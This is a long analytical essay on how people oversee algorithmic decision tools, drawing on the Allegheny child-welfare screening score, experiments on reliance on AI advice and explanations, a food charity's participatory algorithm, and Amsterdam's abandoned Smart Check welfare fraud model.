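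The study has several limits. The corrected score is what the model would have estimated from the right inputs, so staff who agreed with it were not necessarily right about the child. The errors were also not random. A false zero matters only if the family's true record contains something, so families with scores that were too low probably had more history on file than others with the same displayed score, and staff could see that history. Staff would have had a harder time noticing a bad weight in the model, or a bias that affected both the records and the score.

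It is also unclear how much the displayed score influenced staff. After the launch, they screened in 71% of the reports that qualified as mandatory on the corrected score, up from 58% before, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. De-Arteaga and her co-authors attribute the rise to the tool. But if the displayed score had caused it, staff should have screened in fewer of the reports whose scores were far too low, and they apparently did not. Large errors were uncommon, so this estimate may be imprecise. Staff may also have decided many cases without giving the score much weight, which would mean they were largely ignoring the tool rather than correcting its errors.

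### How staff resisted an error they did not know about

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the model's inputs, which implies that staff did not detect it. They could still resist its effects because they had information that the faulty score lacked. They had heard or read what the caller said, and they could look up the family's records in the county's data system, which were still correct.

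Kawakami's team later watched staff use such information. In one case, a high score seemed to come mainly from the record of a father who the call screener knew was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative, whom the tool did not take into account. Staff also discounted high scores that they attributed to separated parents repeatedly reporting each other.

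On the three tests, many of the wrong scores were visible because they conflicted with the file, staff had the experience to recognise that the family's risk was different, and a supervisor could overrule the tool. But a call screener who saw an oddly low score could not tell whether a query had failed or the model had weighted the evidence strangely. Staff limited the damage case by case, but the fault behind the scores persisted.

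An explanation of each score might have exposed it. De-Arteaga's team also considers the possibility that staff would instead have trusted a neat summary of the inputs and stopped checking the original records.

### What staff understood about the tool

Kawakami and her co-authors spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. After years of using the tool, most still knew very little about how it worked, and one asked the interviewer to explain it. They had found their own ways to learn about it. Call screeners would "gamble on what this score's gonna be" before running the tool, and colleagues discussed surprising results across their desks. Some ran the tool without one family member, ran it again with that person included, and compared the two scores.

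These experiments gave them a fair but imperfect understanding of the score. They were right that repeated reports raised it and largely right that younger children scored higher. They also thought that more people in a report meant a higher score. This was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but additional children lowered it. One call screener said the allegations had no effect, then added new ones to a report and saw the score rise. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

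Staff wanted to know which factors the tool used, how much each counted and which family members had contributed to a score. One wondered whether dead relatives could affect the score. Several wanted to change the inputs and see what happened, as some already did unofficially. They also found it hard to apply a two-year prediction when their job, as they saw it, was to decide whether a child was safe now.

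Staff were under pressure to overrule the tool less often. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often they overrode mandatory screen-ins, and some staff said they occasionally went along with a score against their own judgement. The researchers saw one call screener change a recommendation after seeing a high score that was still below the mandatory level. Supervisors had to write down their reasons for each override, but staff who gave feedback this way said the replies mostly explained why the score was right. "The input does not feel like a two-way street," one said. Staff believed they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to. The results from 2016 and 2017 may therefore overstate how many errors the same office would catch today.

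### The dispute over racial disparities

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared staff decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child whom the tool scored 15 or higher. That policy would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool screened in 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points.

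In April 2022 county employees told the researchers that the data contained errors and sent a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* and found gaps of 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 points for staff, so the main result held. The original analysis had also found the tool alone more accurate than staff (51.0% to 46.5%), but the new one found staff slightly more accurate (50.4% to 48.4%), and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The accuracy measure was doubtful anyway, because it counted an investigation as correct if the child was later removed, and removal partly depends on whether the county investigates.

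The narrower gap is also weak evidence that staff recognised racial bias in particular scores. In the original data, they screened out 22.3% of Black children against the tool's recommendation and 17.6% of white children. But those are shares of all the children of each race. As a share of the children whom the tool would have screened in, they come to about 31% and 35%, so staff overruled a high score slightly less often when the child was Black, perhaps because more of those children had very high scores. The gap narrowed mainly because staff followed the tool loosely for everyone. Suppose they had screened in two-thirds of high-scoring children and two-fifths of the rest, regardless of race. The 20-point gap would have shrunk to

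20 × (0.67 − 0.40) ≈ 5 points.

Five call screeners told Cheng's team that they tried to allow for bias by considering how racism might affect who gets reported, while others said they did not look at race at all. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

The comparison is also weak evidence about whether the county should have adopted the tool, because the county never proposed to let the tool decide alone. In the corrected data, the gap was 7.8 points before the launch and 7.1 points after. Later evaluations found larger improvements. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises a study by Stanford researchers that compared 2015–2016 with the 17 months from October 2019. Staff had become less likely to investigate children with low scores and much more likely to investigate those with high scores.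 The racial gap in investigations had shrunk by 32%, although the county does not mark this result as statistically significant, and the later period included the start of the pandemic. The county also cites a separate analysis of its data that found a significant reduction of 46%, and a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado that found one of 50%.

*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children. It suggests that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. If so, the score improved workers' judgment, and a measure of oversight that counted only the tool's errors that workers caught would miss this benefit.

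Critics have continued to challenge the tool. The ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, based on work with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, argues that the tool's design could produce racial disparities in who gets investigated. According to WESA (2023), lawyers in the US Justice Department's civil rights division urged people to file complaints about possible harm to families with disabilities. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* describes one such complaint, on behalf of a couple named Hackney. The county's website still describes the tool as part of call screening, and the department has advised other places considering one.

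### Professional knowledge and participation

Participation probably contributed little to the Allegheny staff's success in catching wrong scores. They had not designed the model and barely knew what was in it. They relied on professional knowledge, such as how to read a family's file and judge a caller's motives, which they would have had even if the county had bought the tool without involving them. Participation was evidently not necessary for catching this kind of error, though it might have made them better at it. The study did not compare them with staff who had helped build the tool.

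However, professional knowledge may fade. De-Arteaga and her colleagues note that the staff they studied had learned to make decisions before the score existed, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. When Kawakami's team visited, four of the nine call screeners had never done the job without the tool. Regular practice at assessing reports without a score might preserve the skill and would cost much less than redesigning the tool with its users.

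Participation could also teach users how the tool works. Someone who knew that the model counted earlier reports would have had reason to suspect a fault on seeing a very low score for a family with a long history. If that person could have called a developer, as the staff at Duke could, they might have got the fault fixed within weeks. This is conjecture, but the county's practice of withholding information from staff made them less likely to discover such a fault.

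With a say in the decisions, staff could also have protected the conditions that their professional knowledge depended on. They could catch wrong scores because the county still let them see the original records and let supervisors overrule the tool, whereas London's controllers had lost both safeguards. Allegheny staff with a real say might have changed how the county monitored overrides.

It is less clear that screening staff should have chosen what the tool predicts. They would probably have chosen immediate danger, which they already knew how to assess. The county wanted a longer-term prediction to complement their assessment. It had some reason to, because before the launch staff had screened out 42% of the reports that the tool would have marked as mandatory.

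## Experiments on control, explanation and trust

Allegheny's call screeners resisted many wrong scores without having helped to build the tool. At Duke, the nurses were more involved in developing Sepsis Watch than the physicians were, and trusted it more. Neither case shows whether taking part in development makes people better at judging a system or only makes them like it more. Experiments can separate the two effects because researchers know which outputs are wrong and can randomly choose who gets a say in the system or an explanation of it.

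### Appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews how researchers measure people's use of AI advice. It defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The overall rate at which someone accepts advice is a poor measure of either.

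Suppose three people receive the same 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 of them right, and anyone who rejects a recommendation gives the opposite answer. User A accepts 90 and rejects ten at random. User B accepts 70 and rejects 30, including 18 of the 20 wrong ones. User C also rejects 30, but at random.

| User | Advice accepted | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
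|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74 |
| B | 70 | 68 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 86 |
| C | 70 | 56 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 62 |

A would probably score highest in a survey about trust but makes 26 errors, while B accepts less advice and makes 14. C accepts as much advice as B and makes 38 errors. A and C would each have made only 20 errors by accepting all the advice. A simple measure of judgement is the share of right advice a person accepts minus the share of wrong advice they accept. This is 85% − 10% = 75 percentage points for B and zero for A and C.

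### A small say in an imperfect forecast

People often stop using a forecasting program once they have seen it make mistakes, even if their own forecasts are worse. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether giving people a little control would reduce it. In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accurate predictions. A statistical model was available, and the researchers told participants that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

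Among participants who could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose them over their own. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. The share who chose to use the model was 47% when they could not change its forecasts, and 71%, 71% and 68% when they could change them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can hardly correct a forecast that is off by 17.5, and participants with this option moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average. They apparently wanted some say in the result, even if it was too little to correct the model's mistakes.

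The option to adjust made people's forecasts more accurate, but mainly because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, 818 people made two rounds of ten forecasts. In the second round, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by an average of 17.9 percentiles, about the same as those who left the forecasts alone (18.2). Those who adjusted them freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves by 24.5. The comparison is rough because people picked their own method, but it gives no sign that they could tell which forecasts needed correcting.

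Letting people adjust the model in the first round also improved their opinion of it relative to themselves. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had only watched it work. Part of this difference may have arisen because those who only watched never found out how poor their own forecasts were.

These results are encouraging for a manager whose staff refuse to use a good model, but they are a warning for oversight, because people were almost as willing to accept a system when their power over it was nearly worthless as when it was five times larger. If staff willingly use a system after its developers have consulted them, that is only weak evidence that they had any real influence over it.

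The experiments do not rule out more useful kinds of control. The participants knew nothing about the students that the model did not, and Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments may help when forecasters have important extra information, as Allegheny's screeners did. Adjusting a finished model's output is also a much smaller role than choosing the model. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that people who can choose among forecasting models may miss the best one but are often good at avoiding the worst. Choice may also increase acceptance, as *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists a say over the training algorithm among the remedies for aversion.

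Involvement can also lower trust. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants looked at images that an AI model had supposedly classified and judged whether each label was right. One group also corrected the mistakes, believing the model would learn from them between rounds. There was no model, and the researchers had made up the labels by hand. The people who gave corrections trusted the model less and thought it less accurate, perhaps because fixing a mistake makes it more memorable. Their lower trust doesn't prove that their judgement was better.

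### A food charity's algorithm

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) gave people a far larger role. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Over a year, 23 people from among the charity's staff, donors, volunteer drivers and employees of recipient organisations helped to design an algorithm that would recommend recipients, and 15 of them completed every session. The people who eat the food did not take part.

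Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, described by eight factors such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since the last donation. A program then estimated how much weight that person gave to each factor. Next, participants wrote their own scoring rules using the same factors. Finally, the researchers showed them both models as graphs, without saying which was which, and went through the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's own choices. Ten of the 15 participants preferred the model the program learned, and five preferred their own rules.

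In the finished algorithm, these personal models vote on each donation. Each model ranks all the eligible recipients, who get points according to their rank. With 100 candidates, the first would get 99 points, the second 98 and the last none. Nearly all the participants wanted some groups to have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The dispatcher sees the 12 highest-scoring recipients, with reasons, and makes the final choice.

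Participants learned much about their own judgement. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not count. Staff discovered that they had each been following different rules. One staff member had assumed that drivers cared mostly about distance, but only some did.

The most interesting result for oversight is that four of the five participants who turned down the learned model did so because their own rules weighed the factors better. A learned model might, for instance, give steadily more weight to larger organisations when the participant saw no reason to. None of the participants had a background in programming, yet they could find a rule in a trained model that they thought was wrong, because the model had only eight factors and a few graphs showed everything it did. Their knowledge of the work was valuable, but using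 it to check the model required a transparency that large neural networks lack. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that models with hundreds of factors would need new techniques.

Trust in the algorithm also grew. One volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could be useful came to trust it "wholeheartedly" after seeing the work behind it and how the models performed. A donor considered it fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, but he would presumably have trusted them just as much if their algorithm had been worse. No comparison group received the same algorithm without helping to build it, and nobody tested whether participants could spot its bad recommendations.

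The researchers tested the algorithm itself by running it on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all. The index was 68 for the staff's decisions and 42 for the algorithm's. The median journey fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5, although the charity had worried that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives. More food also went to poorer areas.

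It is unclear how much of this improvement came from participation. The comparison was with busy dispatchers who tended to pick organisations they had used recently. Choosing recipients at random lowered the Gini index further, to 32, so almost any method that did not rely on memory would have spread the food more evenly. A fairer comparison would be with an algorithm engineers built from the same eight factors without asking anyone. The case for participation is stronger for choosing priorities, because no dataset can settle how many extra miles a fairer distribution is worth.

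Early involvement can also leave people with too much faith in the result. *Explanation Strategies as an Empirical-Analytical Lens for Socio-Technical Contextualization* (Benjamin, Kinkeldey and colleagues, 2021) describes a project at a natural history institution that began with staff workshops, interviews and paper prototypes. The researchers then built a machine learning tool that grouped research projects by theme. When they presented the first prototype, staff took its picture of the institution "as things really are", although the researchers had meant it as a suggestion of who might work together.

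### Explanations and wrong advice

Developers can explain each output instead of involving users. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues tested whether such explanations improve people's judgement on three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that each had a chance to correct the other. Around 100 online workers took part in each version of each task. Some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument.

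When people saw the AI's answer and its confidence score, they reached 89% accuracy on the beer reviews, compared with 82% on their own and 84% for the AI alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer made no significant difference on any task, and accuracy on the beer reviews was 88%. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and the law questions, less accurate when it was wrong. This drop did not occur on the book reviews, possibly because the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people. Explanations written by a human expert did not significantly improve accuracy over the AI's own.

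Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people reasons against the AI's answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with those answers less often, as intended, but their final decisions were no more accurate. They still had to find the right answer themselves, and they got no warning about mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

In a more recent experiment, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*). GPT-5.1 gave advice that was right in exactly 75% of the selected cases. Some participants also saw a written explanation, and some saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone.

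Explanations raised the acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop small enough to be chance. Mishra and colleagues report that explanations improved appropriate reliance, but they score it as the share of correct final decisions. When three-quarters of the advice is right, people can raise that score just by agreeing more. The gap between right and wrong advice accepted is more informative:

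| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
| Advice, separate assessments and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

The share of correct decisions rose by five percentage points, while the gap hardly changed. The researchers likewise conclude that the fuller displays did not help people tell good advice from bad. Anyone who had accepted all the advice would have scored 75%.

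Participants were also more willing to follow the advice when they saw that the photographs and the technical details had led the model to the same conclusion. The researchers had chosen the cases so that such agreement did not indicate accuracy. This was a harsh test, since agreement might well be a sign of accuracy outside the laboratory, but it still shows how easily people take a detail on the screen as confirmation.

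Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. Another, covering 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Language models may worsen the problem because they can argue fluently for a wrong answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study by Si and colleagues in which people who received ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answer was wrong.

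Knowing a task well offers some protection against an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring with help from an AI. When the AI gave only a wrong label, tutors made the wrong decision 66.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the public. When the AI gave only written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. The tutors' error rate when misled was lowest with the label alone.

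These experiments all tested explanations of single outputs, mostly given to people with little at stake. An explanation of a whole model can reveal unwanted rules. Bansal and colleagues point to the pneumonia model in which doctors could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The food charity's participants similarly found such rules from a picture of everything the model did. Explanations may therefore be more useful to domain users during development, when there is time to study the model and change it, than while they are using it at work.

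### The missing trial

A narrow search found no experiments that randomly assigned people to help develop an AI system and then counted how many of its errors they caught, though some may exist. In the closest study, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices learned to diagnose cancer with or without help from an AI. Those who trained with the AI were later better at judging when to follow its advice. They went against wrong advice more often under one definition of a wrong answer but not under another, so the finding is tentative. It suggests that practice with a system can improve users' judgement even if they have no influence over the system.

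A decisive trial would have to separate the effect of influencing a model's development from the effect of practising with it. Researchers could randomly assign nurses, for example, to three groups. The first would help to develop a model, with real power over its target, data and thresholds. The second would spend the same number of hours practising with the finished model and hearing about its known weaknesses. The third would get the usual short introduction. All three would then oversee the same model. If each group had its own, one might catch more errors only because its model's errors were easier to see.

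The test would use past cases with known outcomes, so that no patient was at risk. Some outputs would be wrong because of missing data (as in Allegheny), a misleading rule (like the one about asthma) or a slow decline in accuracy. People who had not attended the development sessions should choose the errors, and many should be of kinds that the sessions never covered. The main results would be the shares of right and wrong outputs that each group accepted. Researchers would ask about trust separately, and record whether anyone who rejected an output also reported a suspected fault in the model.

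The trial need not be enormous. Suppose that nurses with the usual introduction reject 40% of wrong outputs, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. They would need about 385 judgements of wrong outputs in each group if all the judgements were independent. Judgements by the same person tend to be alike, however. If each nurse judged 20 wrong outputs and the correlation between one nurse's judgements was 0.1, the number would rise to

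385 × (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 1,120 judgements, or 56 nurses in each group.

The experiment would need 168 nurses in all, and more if those who attended the same workshops came to think alike. The main expense would be giving 56 of them a real share in development, probably across several hospitals.

If the nurses who had helped to develop the model rejected more of its errors than those who had only practised with it, and accepted as many of its correct outputs, participation would have improved their judgement. If the two groups did equally well, a hospital could get the same benefit from training, even with a model it had bought. If the nurses who had helped to develop it accepted more of its correct outputs and more of its errors, participation would have made them worse at catching errors, however good the model was.

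## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out benefit applications for investigation. Welfare recipients objected to the city using such a system at all, however accurate it was. An experiment with nurses could measure how well people catch a system's wrong outputs, but it could not settle that kind of dispute. The city could see how the model worked, tested it for bias and consulted people who live on benefits, but it still abandoned the project in November 2023.

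Lighthouse Reports (a non-profit newsroom), MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the case together. The city gave them several versions of the model. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' data, so it ran the journalists' tests on that data itself.

### What the model was to decide

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a case worker checks the application and can pass it to the city's investigators. The investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and this may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

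Smart Check was to take over the first step, choosing whom to investigate. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee would then check whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit.

Amsterdam wanted to carry out fewer investigations and have a larger share of them uncover a problem. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. It also had good reason to be careful, as the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and had resigned over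 the scandal in 2021.

### A model that people could read

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for how each feature raises or lowers the risk, then adds up the contributions. It can also learn contributions for pairs of features. Smart Check used 15 features, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. A reviewer could see how much an extra address added to the score, and a case worker could see which data had led to a flag. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that might stand in for them.

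Fraud investigators took part in development as domain users, working with the data scientists. The model also learned from their department's decisions in 3,400 earlier investigations. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" left room for interpretation. If investigators had misjudged one group's applications more often, the model could have learned the same mistake from features that look harmless. A reviewer would see the resulting curves but could not tell from them whether the labels were fair.

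### How the city measured bias

The city therefore tested outcomes as well. It ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. But a model can treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four comparisons for the original model:

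| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city decided to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly between groups.

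This is a defensible choice, but it leaves another inequality in place. The table implies that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40.3% of the others needed no investigation. If the model wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, the risk to an applicant who had done nothing wrong would be

0.15 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 28% for Dutch applicants, and 0.15 ÷ 0.403 ≈ 37% for non-Dutch applicants.

If the groups differ in how many applications merit investigation, equalising one of these measures leaves the other unequal. Someone has to decide which inequality matters more, and neither data scientists nor case workers have special authority to do so. Elisabeth IJmker, an elected city councillor, said such questions belong to politics or ethics and are "something you cannot put into a checkbox".

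By the city's chosen measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than those with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then measured its own case workers in the same way, which few developers do. The case workers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

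To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals among the cases that had merited investigation, and did the reverse among the cases that had not. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than case workers. The developers did not try to correct the gap between men and women, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

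### The 2023 pilot

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It dates the pilot from April 2023, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The number of investigations mostly went up, although the model was meant to reduce it, and the model was hardly better than case workers at finding applications that merited investigation.

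The City of Amsterdam gives a more favorable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published its code and aggregate figures, so outsiders can check its account more easily than the city's. But those figures came from tests the city ran, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The city also could not compare the model with case workers on the same applications, because the model had replaced their screening during the pilot.

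It may be fair to call the gap between men and women "inconclusive". Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large by chance about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the ratio would be the same, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation. In either case, the city could not have shown that the model was fair, which was a condition it had set for continuing.

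### Why the test results did not last

A fairness test measures how a model treats one set of applicants, so the result can change with different applicants even if the model stays the same. More than half of the cases in Smart Check's training data merited investigation, whereas case workers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

A hypothetical model flags 60% of the applications that merit investigation and 20% of those that do not. If half of 1,000 applications merit investigation, it flags 300 correctly and 100 wrongly. If only 70 do, it flags 42 correctly and 186 wrongly, so about four in five flags are wrong. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the pilot had a problem of this kind and thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed it.

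The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The correction may have been right for the old applications but too strong for the new ones. Suppose a model wrongly flags 18% of non-Dutch and 14% of Dutch applicants, and reweighting brings both to 16%. If the uncorrected model would have treated the next year's applicants equally, the same adjustment would leave about 14% of non-Dutch and 18% of Dutch applicants wrongly flagged. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the bias between men and women also reversed, and nobody had corrected for that. Chance or a change in who applied may have contributed.

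More testing before launch would have helped only if the test cases resembled later applicants. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts goes further in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, arguing that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Knowing the model's curves would not have been enough to predict the pilot's results, which also depended on who applied.

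### What case workers and applicants could notice

Case workers had the file and the data behind each flag, and they had the authority to drop the case. This was a reasonable safeguard against a single false alarm, but a 22% difference between women and men shows only in a tally of hundreds of cases. Case workers may also have been unlikely to suspect this bias, because they had wrongly flagged women more often themselves before the model was introduced, so its flags would have looked sensible to them.

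Applicants, as affected persons, have different evidence. Those who filled in the form honestly know at once that a suspicion of fraud is wrong, although they may have overlooked a mistake in the paperwork. They also know what it is like to wait for money while an official goes through their bank statements, a hardship that a count of errors does not include. They usually cannot tell why the city chose them or how it treated others. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association, a union of benefit recipients, feared that such systems would let officials "hide themselves behind digital walls".

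Recipients' organisations can pool these experiences. Anke van der Vliet, who has campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, was not surprised to learn that case workers were biased, because she and her colleagues had "always said that". The advocates also saw problems that a fraud model does not address, such as benefits that lag behind prices. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

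### What the Participation Council was asked

Van der Vliet sat on the Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare and had up to 15 members, all benefit recipients or representatives of interest groups. In late 2021, officials presented Smart Check to the council, explaining its purpose, data and effect on the work, and asked for formal advice. After two more meetings, the council replied in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued", and it took no further part.

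Its three main reasons were that treating features such as year of birth as risk factors was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control. The 3% figure is plausible, given that case workers flagged about 7% of people and more than half of the investigations found nothing.

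The developers removed age and other variables that might cause bias, reduced the number of features and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. The city then continued with the project, having addressed the complaint about year of birth but not the other two. People could see from the readable model how the city would score applicants, but this didn't settle whether it should score them at all. A more accurate model would have strengthened the case that the intrusion was worthwhile, but people could accept every figure and still disagree about how much privacy someone should give up when asking for help.

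On the three tests, the members saw what they considered a failure at the first presentation and recognised it without access to the code, but they had no power to stop it. Their warning came two months before the city's first bias results, though it was too general to count as a prediction of them. The members named age, whereas the city found problems with nationality and sex.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because "there was too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. But the council's view was probably not unusual. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not change benefit recipients' fundamental rejection of it.

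### The city's case for trying

The old process was itself unfair, since it sent investigators after many people who had done nothing wrong and its errors fell unevenly on women and Dutch nationals. A model's bias is easier to measure and adjust than the habits of many separate employees. The city tested the model before the pilot, kept people in charge of every decision, opened its work to journalists and stopped when the results were disappointing. It estimated the cost at about €535,000, less than three months of the projected savings. De Koning and others on the project wanted another 12 months to improve the model.

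Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, points out that by stopping the pilot, the city also chose to go back to a biased process. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias the city had not systematically tried to correct.

De Zwart thought the problems were beyond repair. A model that treats migrants fairly on average may still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular neighbourhoods, and bias is harder to detect in smaller groups. He also questioned whether officials may use data about past behaviour to judge what a citizen will do. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

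The city's argument justified an experiment better than it would have justified regular use, since the pilot gave little sign that the model was fairer or more accurate than the people it replaced. Discovering that case workers were biased was valuable, but the city needed only the bias test to learn this and could act on it without a model. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

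### Consultation without a veto

Amsterdam's treatment of the Participation Council fits the common criticism that participation can make a project look legitimate without giving participants any power. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They describe three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people supply the data or labour that a system depends on, often without consent or pay. Participation as consultation lasts only for a short project. Participation as justice is a long-term partnership built on trust and mutual benefit. They argue that consultation becomes a performance when experts hold the required workshops and then ignore what participants say.

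The people whose 3,400 investigations trained the model participated only in the first sense. *Power to the People?* (2022) would hardly count that, since it holds that participants must know they are participating. The city consulted the council in the second sense and has since taken some credit for it. The city's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* lists Smart Check among its examples and praises the council's "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use, although the council's main advice was not to use it. The register entry sets out the arguments for the model and does not mention the objection. Still, the accusation of participation-washing is only partly fair, because the city's history of the project reports the council's advice to stop and its reasons, and the council's criticism did change the model.

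Defenders of limited participation can reply that non-binding advice is still worth having. Sloane and colleagues accept short consultations where nothing more is feasible, if the organisers design them for the context. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), which draws on interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners, offers guidance on matching methods to goals within practical constraints. Under Amsterdam's guidelines, officials should make the scope of participation clear from the start and explain their choices afterwards, because some decisions will go against citizens' input.

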